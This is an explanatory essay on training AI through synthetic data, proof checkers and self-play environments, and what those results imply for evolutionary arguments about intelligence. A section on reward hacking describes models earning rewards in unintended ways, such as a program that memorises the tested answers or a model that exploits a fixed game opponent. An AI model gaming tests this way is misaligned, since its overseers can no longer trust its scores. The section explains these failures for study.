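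The networks also learned the easy puzzle much more slowly when the researchers shuffled the order of the rows but kept each row intact. Networks trained on complex automata made more use of earlier rows, although the latest row is enough to calculate the next. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this use of earlier rows is what transferred.

"Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos" conjectures that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". Its experiment does not come close to showing this. Most networks eventually solved both puzzles almost perfectly, so those results measure how fast a network learns, not what it can learn. The chess task rewarded imitating people rather than winning. None of the tasks involved language or knowledge of the world, and the networks needed further training for each one.

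### Learning from random programs

Instead of choosing one kind of automaton, an engineer could train a network on the output of many random computations. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, explains that this might work because computation can add structure to random noise, though it cannot add information. For example, typing random bits would produce the 1,000-bit string 0101...01 with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If a 100-bit program can print that string, typing random programs would produce it with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

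Random programs therefore produce patterns with short descriptions more often, much as Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence gives more weight to environments with short programs. No predictor can beat chance on average over every possible dataset, but if computable processes produced the data we care about, much of it will share patterns that a network can learn in advance.

Bloem fed random characters through neural networks with random parameters, then fed much of the output through further random networks. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learned to predict the results. It then predicted all six simple test datasets better than chance without any training on them, and larger models did better. On some of the datasets, but not all, it also beat a simple statistical method that predicts each character from the few before it.

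This is transfer from data that contains no human knowledge, though predicting text better than chance is far from understanding it. Bloem thinks such training mainly teaches general computational structure rather than facts about the world.

### Formal data before text

Most recent work uses abstract data as a short warm-up before ordinary text, a stage called pre-pretraining. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the string. The pairs can be nested, as in ([{}]), or cross, as in ([{])}. Crossing brackets worked best, perhaps because they include long-range connections like those in language but are still easy for a transformer to learn. About 30 million tokens of brackets replaced some 530 million tokens of text.

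Beyond a certain amount, further training on brackets made the model worse at learning language, and warming up on random strings was worse than no warm-up. The attention heads (components that use information from earlier tokens) that had learned to match brackets remained important after training on text. The model did better when the researchers kept only those heads than when they kept the same number chosen at random.

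*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds of rule-based data and found that they improved different skills. Training a small transformer on nested brackets first raised its accuracy at recalling which value went with a given key, in a list of 30 pairs, from 10% to 98%. Training on Rule 110 first raised accuracy at one form of addition from 76% to 91%. Shuffling the symbols within each pretraining sequence removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on their order.

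Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible values. Each sequence followed a new rule, given by a small neural network with random parameters, so the model had to work out the rule from the rows it had seen. Simpler automata helped most when the model trained next on computer code, while more complex ones helped most before training on web text.

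These are the savings that the three teams reported for their largest models.

| Study | Data before text | Largest model | Reduction in tokens needed for the same prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Crossing brackets | 1 billion parameters | 33% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Merging two lists without duplicates | 1.3 billion parameters | 34% for web text, 25% for code |
| Lee and colleagues | Neural cellular automata | 3 billion parameters | About 38% for web text |

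The gains on tests of reasoning and common sense were mostly smaller. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.2% on easy science questions and from 27.6% to 28.3% on choosing a sensible ending to a passage, where guessing would give about 25%. Lee and colleagues gave their model 32 attempts at each school maths problem in a set, and the share it solved at least once rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts at each, the model's score rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

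### Whether the gains last

Two larger studies in autumn 2026 reached different conclusions. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. A warm-up on brackets raised the average score on ten tests by about one percentage point at 3 billion parameters and 0.6 points at 7 billion. One 3-billion-parameter model with the warm-up scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, compared with 62.0 after 84 billion tokens without it.

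Training on brackets made models better at finding and repeating a list from earlier in a passage, but it did not reliably improve their grammar, which was the original reason for using brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore think the benefit comes from learning to retrieve particular items from much earlier in a sequence. Removing duplicates from a list does not require this, and a warm-up on that task lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Jiang and colleagues had found the same task among the most helpful, so results from one training set-up may not carry over to another.

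Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found no advantage from training on abstract rules when they held total computing fixed. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, training on the text more times gave better predictions than using some of the computing for brackets or automata. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens gained nothing either.

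They also reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found that the warm-up improved perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, by 5.4%. They then repeated the comparison, starting both the warmed-up model and the ordinary one with smaller random numbers in the part of the network that represents tokens. This improved the ordinary model's perplexity by 9.0% and left no difference between the two. Some of the reported savings may therefore come from comparing the warm-up with a poorly tuned model.

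When the warm-up was added to the usual training, it helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens. The models began to get worse at predicting the abstract data as soon as training switched to text. Mixing a little of that data into every batch prevented this, but did not clearly improve their predictions of text.

The two results do not directly contradict each other. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured test scores, while Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text. Stern and colleagues tested no model above a billion parameters. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting parameters, so better tuning might remove their gains too. If the benefit is real for large models, it is probably about one point on typical tests.

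### What rules can and cannot teach

Abstract data can teach a model some useful operations. Training on brackets gives it practice at remembering which ones are still open, and training on automata gives it practice at inferring a rule from examples. Some of these skills can be combined. Jiang and colleagues built a network from two models trained on different rules, taking the attention layers from one and the remaining layers from the other. After further training on four simple tasks, it averaged 89% accuracy, compared with 57% for a network that had not first been trained on abstract rules.

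The evidence on search is more limited. AlphaZero learned to guide a search very well, but its designers supplied the search procedure. The experiments with automata and brackets mostly tested prediction and recall, so they provide little evidence about whether training on such data can teach a network to plan.

A model can't learn facts about the world from abstract rules alone. The rows of Rule 110 would be the same whether Paris or Lyon were the capital of France, so a model couldn't learn which is the capital from any amount of training on them. It can't learn word meanings this way for the same reason. In most of these experiments, the researchers discarded what the model had learned about individual symbols before introducing text, because a bracket token has no counterpart in English.

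This does not refute Shulman and Bostrom, because a generally intelligent system could start out ignorant and learn facts afterwards, as children do. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to train models entirely on synthetic data and then teach them meanings from a small, carefully chosen body of text. A system with general ability should need far less text than usual. According to Hu and colleagues, language models need 100,000 to a million times as much language as people do to reach human-level performance. In the most favourable results, models needed a third less text, which barely narrows that gap.

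No system trained only on abstract rules has come close to general intelligence. Each AlphaZero network was superhuman at only one game, and the networks trained on automata or random programs showed only modest transfer. These results are weak evidence that the approach cannot work, because none of the experiments was run at the scale of a modern language model. Yamaguchi and colleagues' largest model used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on brackets, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The largest language models of 2026 probably used about 30 million times as much.

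More computing alone might not be enough. When Lee and colleagues used more automaton data, the benefit levelled off for grids with 10 or 15 values per cell but kept growing for grids with two. They suspect that randomly sampling rules from a larger space produces too few useful ones, and that researchers will need a way to steer the generator towards them.

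## Models trained on human text and then in practice environments

The strongest AI systems of 2026 learned first from human-written text and then by practice. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence as pretraining, then usually fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

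Developers build several kinds of environment for this practice. A coding sandbox is a sealed-off computer in which the model edits and runs programs, and the model's reward depends on whether those programs pass tests. In a simulated computer, the model looks at the screen, clicks and types, and a script checks whether it finished the task. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from what came before.

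### Learning with a proof checker

In the proof checker Lean, people usually write a proof as a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what is left to prove, and the proof is complete when nothing is left. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write Lean proofs in three stages:

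1. It learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language.

The third stage took about as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips can do in 20 days. AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic it uses, so short proofs score best. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts. If one part needs three more tactics and another needs seven, the score from there is −7 rather than −10. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a geometry program, it earned a silver medallist's score, though this took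 days of computing.

AlphaProof also uses a search procedure like AlphaZero's. A simpler method has the model write whole proofs, and Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, set out a version that uses more of Lean's feedback. One training step goes like this:

1. The model writes several proofs of the same theorem. Suppose it writes eight and two are correct.
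2. Lean checks them. A correct proof scores 1 and any other scores 0, so the average is 0.25.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.43. Each correct proof gets +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58.
4. Lean also identifies the first tactic that failed. Tactics before the error get a partial score, while the failed tactic and everything after it get a lower one. The algorithm subtracts the average again and adds the result at the first token of each tactic. If the two scores were 0.5 and 0, the totals there would be −0.33 for a valid tactic in a failed proof and −0.83 for an invalid one.
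5. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with positive totals more probable and tokens with negative totals less probable. It limits how far a single update can move them.

Kim and Yun applied this to a model with 7 billion parameters that was already good at Lean. With 64 attempts per problem, the model went from solving 56.7% of one set of competition problems to 59.2%. On a second set, it stayed at about 19%.

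Practice needs a good starting point because when all eight proofs fail, their overall scores are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would produce a correct proof in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, and a model with random parameters would practically never produce one.

### Absolute Zero and SPIRAL

Two experiments from 2025 partly separate the effects of training on text from the effects of practice. Both started with pretrained models but used no human-written problems in the practice stage.

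In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model set its own coding tasks and then solve them. In some tasks, the model was given a program and either its input or its output, and had to work out the other. In the rest, it had to write a program that fitted several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python ran the programs and checked the answers. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

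The model also earned rewards for setting useful tasks. A task that it always or never solved earned nothing, and any other task earned 1 minus the model's success rate on it. For example, a task solved in one of eight attempts earned 0.875, and a task solved in seven of eight earned 0.125. The formula therefore gives the largest rewards for the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

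In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker and a simple negotiation game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and were rewarded only for the result of the game. The researchers then tested them on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge.

| Experiment and tests | Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
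|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, six maths tests | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| SPIRAL, eight tests | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The gains for the Qwen models are large, considering that nobody gave them mathematics problems to practise on. Similar models that other researchers trained on coding problems chosen by people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The variety of tasks in Absolute Zero also helped. When Qwen2.5-7B practised only predicting outputs, it scored 32.0 in mathematics instead of 38.4.

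The controls in SPIRAL show that the opponent matters. Playing against an opponent that moved at random did not help, and playing against a fixed model helped only until the learner found ways to beat it. In self-play, the learner kept winning about half its games because its opponent improved too. But another control suggests that much of the benefit did not depend on self-play. Qwen3-4B-Base achieved more than half the total gain, reaching 39.7, just by imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

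The starting model made a large difference in both experiments. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 6.8 after training with Absolute Zero, and only 7.2 with an established method that uses mathematics problems chosen by people. The larger Qwen coding model scored lower than the smaller one before training and higher afterwards, so its first score probably understated its ability.

SPIRAL contains a similar clue. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against one of Google's Gemini models, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. But it could already answer 73% of the questions in one of the mathematics tests, so it presumably had the ability to play better and was failing to use it, perhaps because it did not reliably state its moves in the required form. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had ordinary fine-tuning, averaged 37.0 in mathematics,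 almost as high as Absolute Zero's average from the same base model.

### Whether practice adds ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on *Absolute Zero*, tested whether practice adds ability or draws out what pretraining supplied. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 92% chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises that 2% to 80%, the model becomes far more useful, but its score over 128 attempts hardly changes.

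With one attempt, models that had practised did better than their base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead, because when the researchers read the base model's working for 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24. They concluded that the training methods of the time made good reasoning more frequent but did not create new kinds of it.

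In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 school problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, but the original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), some opening words lead a base model to reason better because of the text that accompanies them in its training data. Reinforcement learning might therefore work partly by making those openings more common.

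Other experiments have found something closer to new ability. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, invented a language of symbols so that they would know exactly what their model had seen in pretraining. The model learned single replacements, such as turning *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*. It then had to reduce long strings to one symbol, and was rewarded only for reaching the right one. Reducing the harder strings one replacement at a time would have exceeded the length limit.

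The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, 16 attempts were usually enough. The model had learned to combine steps, for example by turning *bae* directly into *a*. These shortcuts overtook single replacements only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter experiment could have missed them. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when a language model with 4 billion parameters simplified logic circuits. But whether the shortcuts appeared depended on how pretraining had organised the basic steps.

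Shen and colleagues found both effects in chess. They pretrained models on human games and then trained them on puzzles. On easy puzzles, practice mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. How well a model predicted human games before practice was closely correlated with how well it solved puzzles afterwards.

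The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce anything. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the base model has a 1% chance of getting each one right, so that it produces the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If practice raises the chance for each step to 90%, the model succeeds 59% of the time. The ability is then new for practical purposes, even though the base model could sometimes do each step. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that even scores over many attempts are an imperfect measure of what a base model can do. The evidence so far suggests that short training mainly draws out existing ability, while longer training can build further abilities from skills learned in pretraining.

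### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think experience should take over from human data. They foresee an "era of experience" in which AI systems learn autonomously from their own actions and observations. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) introduces a talk in which Sutton presented their argument.

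Zhao and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on problems written by people. Experts cannot write good problems fast enough for increasingly large training runs, and a system smarter than people may learn little from them. AlphaZero is the best precedent, since it became stronger than earlier programs that had started by imitating human games.

Shen and colleagues reply that learning from experience alone is "not yet practical" for reasoning in language. Unlike self-play in chess, practice in language gives an untrained system almost no rewards to learn from, because there are far more possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular ten-token answer at random is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Silver and Sutton could answer that human data is needed only to get started. Shen and colleagues' results partly support this, because the best share of computing to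 spend on practice grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for their model with 20 million parameters. But practice gave limited gains when they began it too early, and pretraining still took most of the computing.

AlphaProof fits a compromise between the two views. Its developers say its own experience took it far beyond the proofs it had imitated, but it began with human text, and its practice material came from problems people had written.

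### Scarce environments and reward hacking

Ngo expected in 2020 that environments would become an obstacle once computing power and algorithms had improved. Developers now treat them as scarce. Anyone can copy a page of text into a training set, but a practice task needs a starting situation, a way to act, a reliable test of success and a suitable difficulty. Liu and colleagues say that every new field requires experts to choose problems, design rewards and check reasoning, which they call a fundamental bottleneck.

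Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of training. AlphaProof's developers had far too few problems in Lean, so they used automatic translation to produce more. The translations did not have to be accurate, because AlphaProof could practise by proving or disproving whatever statement came out. Few other fields have this advantage. A model could still practise on a garbled request for a marketing plan, but nobody could check the result automatically, and the model might learn to do the wrong job.

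Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score in a way that its designers did not intend. For example, if a model has to write a sorting program and the environment checks it on five lists, a program that stores the five right answers will pass, even though it can't sort other lists. Once the model writes such a program, training will make it more likely to write similar ones, because the training algorithm uses only the score.

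Abdulsalam and colleagues measured a related problem in an artificial language where they could check every step. The reward depended on the final symbol, so a model could earn it with steps that broke the rules. One training method had the model imitate successful attempts, including any invalid steps, and the model then produced many more invalid steps.

Reinforcement learning did better because it also used the failures. In a group of attempts at one problem, it makes a step more common if

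(share of successes that contain the step) − (share of failures that contain it)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. Suppose an invalid step appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures. The difference is 50% − 75%, so training discourages the step. But this protects only against errors that do not help. A trick that reliably fools the test will appear mostly in successes, and the same formula will reinforce it.

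Designers can make such tricks harder to use. When the model had to write a program from examples, Absolute Zero showed it only half of them and used Python to test the program on the rest. A model can exploit a fixed opponent in a game just as it can exploit a fixed set of tests. The SPIRAL model that trained against one of Google's models went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving. It had probably learned how that opponent tended to play. Even Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant.

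### Results in 2026

Systems built this way can now do a wide range of work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds if judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name succeeded on 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored 89.3% on a test of computer use and 64.9% on a test of controlling simulated robots, on which its predecessor had scored 27.6%.

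AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that these proofs came with versions that Lean can check.

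No agent trained from scratch in XLand or on abstract rules has shown anything like this range. The proofs are also good evidence that such systems can do more than repeat what they have read, since nobody had written those proofs before. But these results do not amount to general intelligence. Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly three-fifths of the freelance projects, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely.

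These scores are also hard to use as evidence about transfer without knowing which tasks the models practised. If practice in a few fields improves performance in most others, as the Qwen results suggest on a small scale, that fits easy paths better than hard paths, at least for models already trained on a lot of human text.

### What human text supplies

Human text contains the products of both biological evolution and culture. People evolved the ability to use language and to reason about causes, numbers and each other. Over thousands of years, they worked out arithmetic, logic and science, and wrote down both the results and many examples of how to reach them. A model that learns from this text does not have to discover these things itself.

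The success of training models on human text and then in practice environments is weak evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. Even if Hard Intelligence is true and almost no planets with life produce a civilisation, the few civilisations that exist will still have libraries, and their engineers can train models on them. If this method works about as well whether intelligence is hard or easy to evolve, its success barely changes the odds between the two.

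People depend on human culture, as language models do. A child who grew up without language or teaching would not invent calculus, yet we still credit mathematicians with intelligence. Learning from human text is therefore a weak reason to deny that the models are intelligent. But the evolutionary question is where the ability to create and use culture came from. Humans developed it without any earlier civilisation to learn from. Language models have not shown that they could do the same, because they were trained on text that human culture had already produced.

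A better objection starts from the definition of Hard Intelligence, the claim that workable algorithms for intelligence are rare. Within a few decades of research, engineers found a fairly simple method for learning a wide range of abilities from text, which should make us somewhat more confident that workable algorithms are common. But the method may work only because the text already contains so much reasoning to imitate. Evolution might not have been able to reach an algorithm that can absorb a civilisation's knowledge, and such an algorithm might not have helped an animal that had no text to learn from.

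The same problem limits what Absolute Zero and SPIRAL show about abstract environments. Python programs and noughts and crosses are very unlike the natural world, yet practising on them improved skills that nobody had trained directly. This supports Shulman and Bostrom's view that engineers need not copy the natural world to train reasoning. It does not show that such environments are enough by themselves. The same games and programs helped Qwen a great deal but Llama only a little, so much of the result depended on what the models already knew. To test whether abstract environments are enough, researchers would have to start with random parameters and use no human data, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. This is very difficult with language models because of the lack of early rewards.

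Success by this route does bear directly on another premise of the evolutionary argument, that building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom had to infer this from what evolution managed without help. The results of 2026 are much stronger evidence of what engineers can build with the help they have than the history of life could be.
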